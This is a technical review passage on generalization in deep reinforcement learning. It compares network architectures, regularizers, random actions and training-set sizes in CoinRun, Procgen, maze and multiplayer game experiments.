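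Wider networks learned faster on unlimited levels and did better on new levels after training on 500, though some games benefited much more than others. Nature-CNN had learned to play CoinRun reasonably well in the earlier study, but it almost completely failed to train on the Procgen suite. Most Procgen games are harder to learn than the original CoinRun, and even the Procgen version of CoinRun no longer paints the character's velocity onto the image. A network that finished 90% of levels in the original CoinRun may have been close to its limit there.

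This is good evidence that width helps, but the channel multiplier also enlarges the dense layer after the last grid, because that grid has more channels too. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) count 626,256 weights in IMPALA-CNN at normal width, including its output layers, and 1,441,680 at double width. The dense layer holds about 84% of the weights in the first network and 73% in the second, and the extra weights there turn out to be of doubtful use.

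### The step from grid to list

Trumpp and colleagues came to the dense layer by accident. They were testing a method that removes weights during training, and a programming mistake made it remove weights only from that layer. Almost nothing of the layer remained, and the agent still played well. They then replaced the flattening step with global average pooling, which reduces each channel to a single number by averaging over the whole grid:

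$$m = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{64}}{64}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{64}$ are one channel's values at the 64 positions of the 8-by-8 grid, and $m$ is the number that replaces them. The double-width network ends in 64 channels, so its dense layer receives 64 numbers instead of 4,096 and shrinks from 1,048,832 weights to 16,640. The convolutional layers are unchanged. The researchers call this network Impoola-CNN.

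They trained PPO agents on all 16 Procgen games for 25 million timesteps, mostly on sets of 200 easy levels and with five runs per game. The largest Impoola-CNN scored 17% higher on new levels than IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer weights. At double width, the two networks scored almost the same on the training levels, so most of the gain on new levels came from a smaller gap between training and new-level scores. In the hard setting, with 1,000 levels and 100 million timesteps, Impoola-CNN scored higher on both training and new levels. It also scored higher when the agents trained on unlimited levels, so pooling helps agents both learn to play and generalize.

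CoinRun and *Ninja* were among the exceptions. On easy levels, IMPALA-CNN beat Impoola-CNN in both games, especially early in training. Both games keep the character in the center of the image, so a saw ten pixels to the right of center is always ten pixels in front of the character. Averaging over the grid discards part of that information. Impoola-CNN's advantage was largest in games such as *BigFish*, where the player moves around the screen and the positions of objects relative to the player matter. When the researchers shifted the fish across the image in *BigFish*, Impoola-CNN's action probabilities changed much less than IMPALA-CNN's.

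IMPALA-CNN's curve in CoinRun showed signs of overfitting even on easy levels. The exception disappeared in the hard setting, where Impoola-CNN also finished ahead in the games with a centered character. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that knowing exact positions speeds up early learning in such games but also gives the network something to overfit to. A compromise that averages down to a 2-by-2 grid, and so keeps rough positions, matched IMPALA-CNN in the centered games. In the other games, it beat IMPALA-CNN but did worse than full pooling.

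IMPALA-Large also ends in a 2-by-2 grid. Cobbe and colleagues described it as deeper and wider, but its two extra blocks also cut the dense layer from about 525,000 weights to 66,000. Its advantage over IMPALA-CNN may therefore come partly from the smaller dense layer. Nobody seems to have tested this on the original game, and the wider and deeper convolutional layers may explain the whole advantage.

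Experiments on Atari games support the same conclusion. In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) trained Rainbow agents with IMPALA-CNN on 20 games. Rainbow agents estimate the value of each action instead of learning a policy directly. Widening every layer fourfold lowered the scores. Enlarging only the dense layer, to reach the same total number of weights, lowered them by nearly as much, so the harm seems to come from the connection between the grid and the dense layer. With global average pooling, both wider and deeper networks improved.

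The results on depth are harder to interpret. Adding four residual blocks to a network with an enlarged dense layer greatly raised its scores, but in a separate comparison, extra depth hurt the standard network unless it had pooling.

These Atari agents play the games they trained on, so their scores don't measure performance on unseen levels. Such findings also don't always carry over to PPO. Trumpp and colleagues tried two methods that had helped value-based agents on Atari, gradually removing weights and resetting inactive neurons, and neither improved PPO on Procgen. Pooling is better supported because it helped in both settings. The explanations still differ in detail. Sokar and Castro found most of the inactive neurons in the dense layer. In Trumpp and colleagues' PPO agents, that layer recovered during training, and the lasting difference was in the second convolutional layer.

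The classification networks that Song and colleagues tried on 100 CoinRun levels also loosely fit this account. AlexNet, CifarNet and the two VGG networks, which end in large fully connected stages, all scored 3.0 on new levels. Networks that end in global average pooling, including the ResNet, Inception and MobileNet families, scored between 4.0 and 6.5. But the second group also uses batch normalization and the first does not, so the higher scores could come from either difference or both.

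## What regularization and random actions changed at 500 levels

Besides using a better network, researchers in supervised learning usually reduce overfitting with regularization, which means any change to training that makes it harder for a network to fit the peculiarities of its training data. Regularization was rare in deep reinforcement learning before CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that researchers saw no benefit from it because they tested agents on their training levels. Separate test levels could reveal a benefit, so the team tried four standard regularizers and two ways of making the agents' play more random.

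### Why 500 levels

Cobbe and colleagues ran all of these experiments on the same 500 training levels, mainly with IMPALA-CNN. They had already seen substantial overfitting at that size, which left room for a useful method to improve results. On the 2019 test, IMPALA-CNN agents without regularization collected the coin on 80.3% of new levels, compared with 98.3% for agents trained on the unbounded set. A perfect regularizer could have gained about 18 points on that test and about 41 on the hard test of 2018.

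Training sets of other sizes would have been less informative than 500 levels. With 4,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN was within 2.4 points of the agents trained on unbounded levels on the 2019 test, which left little room for improvement. With 100 levels, even switching from Nature-CNN to IMPALA-CNN had not improved results on new levels, so a method that works at other sizes might have looked useless.

Each setting had three training runs. Unregularized IMPALA-CNN agents with 500 levels had a standard deviation of 1.07 points between runs on the 2019 test. If the regularized agents varied as much, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be

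$$\sqrt{\frac{1.07^2 + 1.07^2}{3}} \approx 0.87 \text{ points}$$

so the experiment could not reliably detect gains much smaller than 2 points. The true figure may be lower, because these three runs shared one training set and the runs behind the 1.07 did not.

Cobbe and colleagues published the success rates from these experiments only as charts. In the text, they state the best settings and the ranking of some of the methods, and they report that other networks gave qualitatively similar results.

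### Penalizing weights and switching off outputs

L2 regularization, also called weight decay, adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimizes. If $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $\theta_i$ are the weights and $w$ is the strength of the penalty, the network minimizes

$$L + \frac{w}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, each update then becomes

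$$\theta_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha w)\,\theta_i - \alpha\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

L2 regularization shrinks each weight a little at every update, so a weight stays large only if training on the game keeps increasing its size. A weight that helps detect saws is reinforced on hundreds of levels, but one that helps only to recognize a single level is reinforced only when that level comes up.

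Cobbe and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 0.00025 and found 0.0001 the most effective. The agents trained with Adam, an algorithm that divides each weight's adjustments by the recent size of its gradients. When the game produces only small gradients for a weight, Adam enlarges its adjustments, including the shrinkage from the penalty. The penalty therefore acts most strongly on weights that contribute little. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate of 0.0005, the penalty would have hardly mattered, shrinking a weight by one part in 20 million per update, or about 0.5% over the 94,000 updates of a full run.

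Dropout sets each output of a layer to zero with probability $p$ during training. The network can't rely on any one output being present, which should discourage it from tying an action to one narrow combination of features. Cobbe and colleagues tried values of $p$ from 0 to 0.25, and 0.1 worked best. At that value, dropout would set about 26 of the 256 outputs in IMPALA-CNN's dense layer to zero at a time.

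Agents with dropout learned more slowly, so Cobbe and colleagues trained them for 512 million timesteps instead of 256 million. L2 regularization and dropout both noticeably reduced the generalization gap, but dropout reduced it less, even with twice the training. The best strength for each method is the one with the highest test score, and the highest of several noisy averages tends to be a little too high, so the charts may slightly overstate the benefit of both methods.

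### Painted rectangles and batch normalization

Data augmentation alters the training material in ways that should not change the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues used a modified form of Cutout that covers parts of each image with several randomly colored rectangles of varying size. An agent that plays the same level thousands of times then sees a different version of each scene every time, and any single cue that identifies the level is sometimes hidden. One drawback in CoinRun is that a rectangle can also cover a saw.

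Cutout, which covers parts of the image, resembles domain randomization, which roboticists use to prepare a robot trained in simulation for the real world. They vary the look of the simulation so much that the real world looks like one more variation. Cobbe and colleagues chose Cutout for its simplicity. They expected other augmentations to work about as well, and the best choice to differ between games.

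For each channel, batch normalization subtracts the average over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}$$

The network then applies a learned scale and shift. Batch normalization mainly makes training faster and more stable, but it also regularizes, because the network's output for an image depends slightly on the other images in the batch and so varies from batch to batch. Cobbe and colleagues added it after every convolutional layer of IMPALA-CNN. They normalized with the current batch's statistics during training and with a moving average of those statistics during testing. Using the moving average removes the noise.

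Cutout and batch normalization both raised success on new levels. When Cobbe and colleagues combined them with L2 regularization, the agents did only slightly better than with any one of the three. The researchers concluded that the methods may address similar causes of overfitting. That is plausible, but the small combined gain could also mean that one method interfered with the others.

### What happened when others repeated the comparison

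Igl, Ciosek and colleagues found evidence of such interference in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019). They used the same code, network and 500 training levels, and tested on new levels of the highest difficulty, as in the 2018 version. They also found that a weight penalty of 0.0001 worked best of the values they tried.

Igl and colleagues started with agents that had L2 regularization and Cutout, and added one method at a time. Batch normalization and dropout both lowered the score on new levels, and batch normalization lowered it most. So the agent with all three of Cobbe and colleagues' methods (L2, Cutout and batch normalization) scored lower than the one with only L2 and Cutout. This is compatible with the finding that batch normalization helps on its own.

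One reason may be that batch normalization weakens the effect of an L2 penalty. If all the weights that produce a channel double, the channel's values double, and so do their average and standard deviation. The normalized values stay the same:

$$\frac{2x - 2\mu}{2\sigma} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The penalty can therefore shrink those weights without limiting what the layer computes. It mostly changes how large each update is relative to the weights, which is not its intended effect. Igl and colleagues mention this interaction only as a possible explanation.

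Bertran and colleagues tried a similar sequence in *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, with the recurrent IMPALA-CNN agents that they had used to look for shortcuts. They measured the average return per episode, which is 10 if the agent always collects the coin. The last column shows how far each agent's mix of actions was from the unbounded agent's on new levels, as a KL divergence:

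| Agent | Return on training levels | Return on new levels | Divergence from the unbounded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization only, 500 levels | 9.74 | 7.47 ± 0.25 | 0.57 |
| With L2 added | 9.56 | 7.49 ± 0.22 | 0.19 |
| With L2 and Cutout added | 9.36 | 7.99 ± 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Batch normalization and L2, unbounded set | 9.14 | 9.05 ± 0.23 | – |

Adding L2 regularization made practically no difference to success on new levels. Adding Cutout on top of L2 raised mean reward by 0.5, or about 5 percentage points of success rate. Together they closed about a third of the 1.58 gap in mean reward between the agent trained with neither and the agent trained on an unbounded set of levels.

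The lack of gain from L2 is weak evidence against Cobbe and colleagues' result, because Bertran and colleagues used a penalty of 0.00002, a fifth of the value that both other groups found best. Every agent in their comparison also had batch normalization, so its effect can't be determined from the table, and it may have weakened the effect of the penalty. The penalty did reduce the divergence from the unbounded agent's playing style by two thirds, although part of that may only reflect that the unbounded agent had the same penalty. The agent still collected practically no more coins, so playing more like the unbounded agent on average is not enough to match its performance.

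### One level with a new background

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, set a different test. They trained agents on a single CoinRun level for 100 million timesteps, then changed only the style of its background. The layout, the obstacles and the right actions stayed the same. For dropout and L2 they used the settings that Cobbe and colleagues had found best. The table shows averages over three runs:

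| Method added to PPO | Success with the training background (%) | Success with new backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 34.6 ± 4.5 |
| Dropout | 100 | 25.3 ± 12.0 |
| L2 | 98.3 | 34.1 ± 5.4 |
| Batch normalization | 93.3 | 31.5 ± 13.1 |
| Cutout | 100 | 41.9 ± 5.5 |
| Random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation | 100 | 43.1 ± 1.4 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 100 | 78.1 ± 3.5 |

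Dropout, L2 and batch normalization did not help. Cutout gained 7.3 points, but this is less than twice the standard error of the difference, so the gain is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues' own method passes each image through an extra convolutional layer whose weights they redraw at random throughout training. The layer changes colors and textures but leaves shapes and positions mostly intact. The agent receives an unaltered image a tenth of the time. An extra term in the training loss makes the network's internal features similar for the altered and unaltered versions of an image. During testing, the agent averages its action probabilities over ten random layers.

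The contrast with Cutout suggests that an augmentation works when it varies the things that will differ in the test. Cutout hides parts of an image but doesn't change the colors of the rest. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in an image classification task where all the training dogs were bright and all the training cats dark, and the test reversed this. A standard network classified 40.3% of the test images correctly. Cutout raised that to only 41.2%, while removing the color raised it to 70.9% and the random layer raised it to 84.4%.

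This experiment provides little evidence about the 500-level results. Its agents trained on one level, so no regularizer could use differences between levels to separate useful features from useless ones. The agents had also seen only one background in training, whereas Cobbe and colleagues' test levels used the same themes as the training levels.

Lee and colleagues also trained agents on 500 levels with half of the themes and tested them on 1,000 levels with the other half. Agents with Cutout succeeded on 39.8% of the test levels and agents with the random layer on 58.7%. Both figures are far below the 80.3% that unregularized IMPALA-CNN reached on the 2019 test. Unfamiliar graphics seem to be a large additional obstacle, though the two tests may differ in other ways.

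### Why noise inside the network can harm learning

The noise that dropout and batch normalization add leaves the training examples unchanged in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning the policy produces the training data, so the noise affects the data too. Igl and colleagues identify three ways this can do harm.

The noise can change the agent's actions during play. If dropout zeroes an output that the network needs to detect a saw, the character may run into the saw, ending the episode before the agent reaches the rest of the level. This does the most harm in long levels, where the later sections are already hard to reach.

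Noise also disturbs PPO's limit on policy changes, which depends on the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's new probability and its probability when the agent chose it. For example, the network might give jumping a probability of 50% with one set of outputs silenced when the agent acts, but 30% with a different set silenced during the update. Then $\rho_t$ is 0.6 even though no weight has changed. If the jump turned out badly, PPO makes no correction, because a ratio below its lower limit of 0.8 is treated as a large enough change. Noise in the opposite direction can likewise prevent PPO from reinforcing a good action.

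The value estimates also get worse. PPO calculates each advantage from the difference between successive estimates, so noise in them makes some actions look better or worse than they are.

Igl and colleagues' remedy, selective noise injection, turns the noise off while the agent plays and when the network estimates values. The policy update then combines a learning signal calculated without noise and a noisy one that keeps the regularizing effect. For dropout, they found that silencing the same outputs throughout each batch of experience worked better than removing dropout entirely. The original CoinRun code already kept the silenced outputs fixed within each batch, so Cobbe and colleagues' dropout agents had avoided at least part of the problem.

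Suspending the noise reduced the harm from dropout, but agents with L2 and Cutout still did better without it. The method worked best with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the network can pass on about an image. Instead of fixed numbers, the network outputs a probability distribution $p(z|s)$ for each image $s$, and draws from it the numbers $z$ that determine the action. Training adds the penalty

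$$\beta\, D_{KL}\big[\,p(z|s)\ \|\ \mathcal{N}(0,1)\,\big]$$

which is zero when the distribution is the same standard normal distribution for every image, so that $z$ carries no information about the game. Every detail that the network passes on raises the penalty, and $\beta$ sets the price.

Agents that combined the bottleneck with L2, Cutout and selective noise clearly beat all the others on new hard levels. Without L2 and Cutout, agents with the bottleneck learned quickly at first, but their success on new levels later declined. Igl and colleagues infer that the bottleneck helps the agent find general features early, when it has seen little of the game, but doesn't stop it from overfitting later.

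### Random actions and the entropy bonus

Cobbe and colleagues' other approach was to add randomness to the agent's actions. The first method, ε-greedy action selection, replaces the agent's choice with a random action with probability ε at every timestep. Researchers had used it on Atari games to make agents explore and to guard against overfitting. In CoinRun, six of the seven possible random actions differ from the one the agent chose. With ε at 0.1, for example, an agent following a memorized route of 80 timesteps would finish it without a changed action less than once in 1,000 attempts.

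The other method raises PPO's entropy bonus above its usual 0.01, which makes the policy itself more random. Its effect is easiest to see in a single isolated decision. If an agent maximizes its average advantage plus $k$ times the entropy, the best probability for each action $a$ is

$$\pi(a) \propto e^{A(a)/k}$$

where $A(a)$ is the action's advantage. Take two actions whose advantages differ by 0.02. With $k$ at 0.01, the policy chooses the better one about seven times as often as the other. With $k$ at 0.02, it does so less than three times as often. (PPO programs usually rescale the advantages, so these ratios illustrate the mechanism and don't describe actual CoinRun agents.) The agent thus keeps trying actions that look only slightly worse, and a route that depends on exact timing becomes less reliable.

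Both methods of making the agent's actions more random slowed training, so Cobbe and colleagues doubled its length to 512 million timesteps. The two methods raised success on new levels by similar amounts. In the 2018 version of the paper, the researchers wrote that the improvement was larger than with any of the regularizers.

The longer training complicates this comparison. In the 2018 version, Cobbe and colleagues reported that the baseline agent began to overfit at about 200 million timesteps, after attempting each of its 500 levels about 3,000 times. The baseline in the randomness experiment trained for another 300 million timesteps beyond that point, so part of the gain may come from comparing with an agent past its best. That part is probably small, because they expected early stopping to raise the final test score only slightly. Early stopping also requires a third set of levels for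 choosing when to stop, because choosing by the test score would make that score too favorable.

These results don't necessarily contradict Igl and colleagues, because random actions avoid two of the three problems that dropout causes. Overriding an action adds no noise to the network's calculations, so the probability ratios and value estimates stay exact. A random action can still end an episode early, as dropout can, and this probably contributed to the slow training.

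Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining either kind of randomness with the other regularizers, and write that they don't know why. Perhaps agents trained with these combinations learned too slowly, but the published charts don't show whether they did. The researchers also expected randomness to help less in games that already contain a lot of it.

### Mazes that agents memorized despite randomness

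Several months before CoinRun, *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) had found much less benefit from randomness in maze games. The study trained agents on 10 to 10,000 mazes generated from seeds and tested the agents on other mazes. The agents had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid those with negative ones, and a perfect episode earned 2.1.

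To measure pure memorization, Zhang and colleagues also made some training mazes irregular. They reversed the sign of each object's reward with a fixed probability, and the seed fixed the outcome, so an object that was bad in a given maze was always bad there. With a probability of 0.5, an object's appearance says nothing about its reward. An agent can then score well only by remembering each maze, and it can't do well on new ones. The table shows averages for the three best agents with a convolutional network in the simplest type of maze:

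| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, new mazes | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The agents could memorize the random rewards of 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. With normal rewards, the training score was 2.1 at every size, so it could not show which agents would fail on new mazes.

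Zhang and colleagues then tried training with sticky actions at probability 0.25, the method that had revealed the Brute's memorization on Atari games, and with random starting places in the maze. Random starts raised the scores on new mazes a little, and sticky actions gave similar results, alone or combined with random starts. But the agents still learned the random rewards of their training mazes almost perfectly. Their policies already chose actions partly at random and were trained with an entropy bonus, which had not prevented overfitting either.

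Sticky actions and random starts also failed to detect overfitting. Agents trained without them kept high scores on their training mazes when tested with either one, even if they did badly on new mazes. Agents trained on 10 mazes did far worse on new mazes than agents trained on 10,000, but testing with sticky actions at any strength barely showed a difference between them. Both changes pushed the agent only slightly off course, and a convolutional network, unlike the Brute, could react to that.

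The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cobbe and colleagues found that randomness raises success on new levels. Zhang and colleagues also found a small rise, but they put more weight on their finding that an agent could still memorize. A CoinRun agent with random actions can improve on new levels while still recognizing many of its training levels.

The benefit of random actions may vary in size because the games differ. An agent pushed one square off its path in a maze can usually step back, so a memorized route still works. A wrong action in the middle of a CoinRun jump can be fatal, so an agent that takes risky routes collects fewer coins, and training favors safer play more strongly. In the mazes with random rewards, no general skill could replace memory, even with random actions.

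The kinds of randomness also differ. Sticky actions repeat the agent's previous action, so they change nothing while the agent keeps running in one direction. Machado and colleagues point out that the agent can also send a new action at any time, and it takes effect immediately three times in four. By contrast, Cobbe and colleagues' overrides can make the character jump or turn around at any moment. Nobody has separated these explanations by running the same kinds of randomness in both games.

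### When a random policy is the better one

Disrupting memorized routes is one possible reason why randomness helps on new levels. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, gave another. They argue that a finite training set leaves the agent uncertain about how a new level works, even if the screen shows everything relevant. Many different rules fit the training levels equally well, and the agent can't tell which of them holds in the level in front of it. For the agent, this is like playing a game in which part of the situation is hidden. Its goal is then to do well on average over all the possibilities:

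$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the experience from the training levels, $M$ is one version of the game consistent with it, $P(M|D)$ is the probability of that version given $D$, and $J_M(\pi)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ would earn in it. Ordinary training optimizes the policy for the training levels without accounting for uncertainty about which version is correct. If the agent has no memory, the best policy under this uncertainty can be one that chooses some actions at random.

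Suppose an obstacle in a new level has two possible solutions, each with a 50% chance of being right, and a wrong attempt leaves the character where it was. An agent that always picks the more probable action sees nearly the same image after a failure and picks the same action again, so in half of such levels it stays stuck until the 1,000 timesteps run out. An agent that chooses at random between the two gets past in two attempts on average, and is still stuck after ten attempts in only about 1 in 1,000 levels.

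Randomness brings no such advantage if the wrong action is fatal, because neither agent gets a second attempt and both survive half of the time. An agent with memory doesn't need randomness, since it can try one solution and then the other. Cobbe and colleagues' main agents had no memory. Randomness can be most useful to such agents, but only at obstacles that allow another attempt.

Keshari's CoinRun agents fit this account, since they scored much higher when they sampled their actions than when they always took the most probable one. But they trained for only 8 million timesteps, so they were probably uncertain simply because they had not finished learning. A closer test would train agents with a high entropy bonus for the full 256 million timesteps, then compare the two ways of choosing actions on new levels.

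Ghosh and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that trains several policies on different subsets of the levels and penalizes them for disagreeing. They report clear gains on new levels in Procgen games. Bertran and colleagues had earlier used a similar method on the original CoinRun. They divided the 500 levels into ten subsets and trained a separate policy for each, on top of a shared network. The average of the ten policies played both the training levels and the new ones. If half of the policies favor a running jump and half favor waiting, the average policy jumps half of the time, so it is most random where policies trained on different levels disagree.

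This agent averaged 8.23 on new levels, compared with 7.49 for a single policy with the same L2 penalty and batch normalization. It also did better than an otherwise similar group of ten policies that each played their own levels, so the gain depended partly on having the average policy collect the experience. When the average policy plays, a shortcut that works in only one subset of levels rarely leads to reward.

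## How many levels other games needed

The counts of 4,000 and 16,000 levels come from CoinRun alone, played by agents without memory. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment in two other games, CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes, in which an agent must remember what it has seen. They kept IMPALA-CNN and added an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent layer that learns what to store from earlier timesteps and what to erase.

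### Two games that need memory

CoinRun-Platforms has larger levels than CoinRun, with several coins scattered across the platforms. Each coin earns 1 point, and an agent that collects them all earns 9 more. The levels contain moving monsters, and an episode ends when the character dies or collects all the coins, or after 1,000 timesteps. The agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps, so it helps to remember which platforms it has already searched. The agent also needs memory to judge the character's speed, because the images lack the painted squares that show velocity in CoinRun.

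In RandomMazes, the agent has 500 timesteps to find a goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. It sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it. In the largest mazes the patch covers 13% of the cells, so the agent must remember which corridors were dead ends.

### CoinRun-Platforms

Because CoinRun-Platforms is much harder than CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 2 billion timesteps, about eight times as long as on CoinRun. The table shows average scores over three runs. The gap and the shortfall (how far a score is below the unbounded agents' score on new levels) are in points of score here, not percentage points, and are calculated from unrounded figures.

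| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels | Gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Unbounded | 16.0 | 15.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

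Agents trained on 100 levels scored 2.2 on new levels, equivalent to collecting about two coins. With 6,400 training levels, the gap between training and test scores was smaller than the variation between runs. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that overfitting ended at around 4,000 levels, similar to their figure for CoinRun.

CoinRun-Platforms needed about 6,400 levels to almost close the gap, but agents with an unlimited supply scored 40% higher on new levels than agents with 6,400. The shortfall was still 2.1 points at 102,400 levels, more than three times its standard error, and shrank to about the size of its standard error only at 409,600. Extra levels therefore kept raising the test score past 100,000.

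### RandomMazes

In the mazes the gap itself took far longer to close. These are success rates from the 2019 version of the paper, again averaged over three runs:

| Training mazes | Success on training mazes (%) | Success on new mazes (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 15.2 |
| 8,000 | 98.5 | 83.3 | 15.1 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 |
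| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 5.6 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| Unbounded | 98.8 | 99.4 | −0.5 |

With 16,000 mazes, the agents failed on about one new maze in eight and about one training maze in 120. In CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN agents had a gap of only 1.8 points between training and new levels with 4,000 levels. (The 2018 version reported a gap of 32.1 points with 16,000 mazes because it tested only on mazes more than 20 cells wide.) The gap for mazes closed somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 mazes. The small negative gap in the last row is within the variation between runs.

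A likely reason is that recognizing a maze helps an agent more than recognizing a CoinRun level. A CoinRun agent always heads right, whether or not it knows the level, but an agent in a familiar maze can go straight to the goal instead of searching for it. Cobbe and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 in all three games, so reaching the goal after 50 timesteps instead of 250 would raise its value at the start from 0.78 to 0.95 of the reward. The agent's memory also makes both mazes and CoinRun levels easier to recognize.

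Cobbe and colleagues' LSTM agents became nearly optimal with enough levels and training, but generalized relatively poorly before that. The researchers considered the LSTM itself a possible cause and wondered whether another kind of memory would do better, but left the question open.

### Why the training score fell and then rose

Training scores in CoinRun-Platforms fall from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rise to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The fall is about seven times its standard error and the rise about nineteen times, so neither is likely to be noise.

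The fall occurs because 1,600 levels are harder to memorize than 100. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, as they later did for rising training scores in Procgen. Some levels are much easier than others, and a larger set makes the agent more likely to learn skills that carry over between levels.

Several results fit this account. From 6,400 levels upward, training and test scores rise together and never differ by more than 0.4 points, so the improvement must come from skills that work on any level. In RandomMazes, success on the training mazes also rose, from 92.1% with 1,000 mazes to 99.2% with 16,000. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues also removed the curriculum by training agents on only one very hard level in each of eight games, including CoinRun. After 200 million timesteps, the average return was zero in all eight games, on levels where random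 play almost never reaches a reward.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, tested whether the choice of training levels matters. Their method gives each level a score after an episode of $T$ timesteps:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left|\hat{A}_t\right|$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage that PPO calculates anyway. If the agent always solves a level or always fails it, the network predicts the result well and the score is low. The score is highest for levels that the agent has only begun to solve. The method replays high-scoring levels more often, and also returns to levels that it has not used for a long time, because their scores are out of date.

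In two MiniGrid tasks (simple grid worlds of rooms, doors and keys), the method gave agents increasingly difficult levels without any information about which levels were hard. In Procgen, it significantly improved scores on new levels in 10 of 16 games, compared with drawing levels uniformly at random. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), agents trained with the same method on only 6,000 levels of a MiniGrid task scored higher on new levels than agents trained on levels drawn uniformly from all 4 billion or so.

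These experiments make the curriculum explanation plausible, but they don't establish it for CoinRun-Platforms, where agents drew levels uniformly and the generator has no difficulty setting. Cobbe and colleagues inferred the curriculum from the shape of the curve, but skills that carry over between equally hard levels would also raise the training score.

The agents had also not finished learning at 2 billion timesteps. With unlimited levels, training converged only after about 6 billion timesteps, at a score of about 20, compared with the 16.0 in the table. The rising part of the curve may show only that agents with more levels learn faster. With three times the training, agents with 1,600 levels might have caught up in their scores on their own training levels, and the curve might have flattened.

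### Sixteen games in Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues used the Procgen suite to test how well the CoinRun results carried over to other kinds of game. In each of the suite's 16 games, they trained PPO agents for 200 million timesteps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with four runs per set. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

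The researchers nevertheless recommended 500 training levels as the standard test of generalization, partly to limit computation and partly because agents begin to generalize at around that number. A single run on one game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), so one run on every game takes 384 GPU-hours for each number of levels tested. For the easier version of each game, they recommended 200 levels and 25 million timesteps, which takes about 3 GPU-hours. Neither 200 nor 500 levels was meant to be enough for an agent to play new levels well.

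### About 1,000 levels in four multiplayer games

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2022), McKee, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind found that agents needed far fewer levels. They used four grid-world games for two to eight players: harvesting apples that stop growing back if the group takes too many, crossing a crowded area without colliding, a cooking game for two, and a version of capture the flag. The agents trained on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels until their rewards stopped improving, with ten runs for each number of levels (nine in capture the flag). The trained agents then played 100 new levels.

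The gap approached zero at around 1,000 levels in all four games. The number is approximate because the researchers tested no set sizes between 100 and 1,000 levels or between 1,000 and 10,000.

In capture the flag, test performance still improved slightly beyond 1,000 training levels. McKee and colleagues rated the teams with Elo, the system used for chess players. On new levels, teams trained on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels had ratings of 1,248, 1,349 and 1,369. Under the standard Elo formula, the 1,000-level team would win about 64% of its games against the 100-level team, and the 10,000-level team would win about 53% against the 1,000-level team.

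Training performance tended to decline as levels were added, without the dip and recovery seen in CoinRun-Platforms. In capture the flag, the rating on a level that every team had practiced peaked at 100 training levels. But agents trained on only one level had very uneven results. McKee and colleagues suggest that learning to navigate a single large level with rare rewards is hard without the natural curriculum that a mix of levels provides.

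### What sets the number

The level counts at which the gap nearly closed differ by a factor of about 100:

| Games | What the agent sees | Levels needed to nearly close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four multiplayer games (McKee and colleagues) | A window around the player | About 1,000 |
| CoinRun with IMPALA-CNN | The area around the character | About 4,000 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | Part of the level | About 6,400 |
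| Procgen, 16 games | Part or all of the level | Up to 10,000 |
| RandomMazes | 9 by 9 cells | 64,000 to 128,000 |

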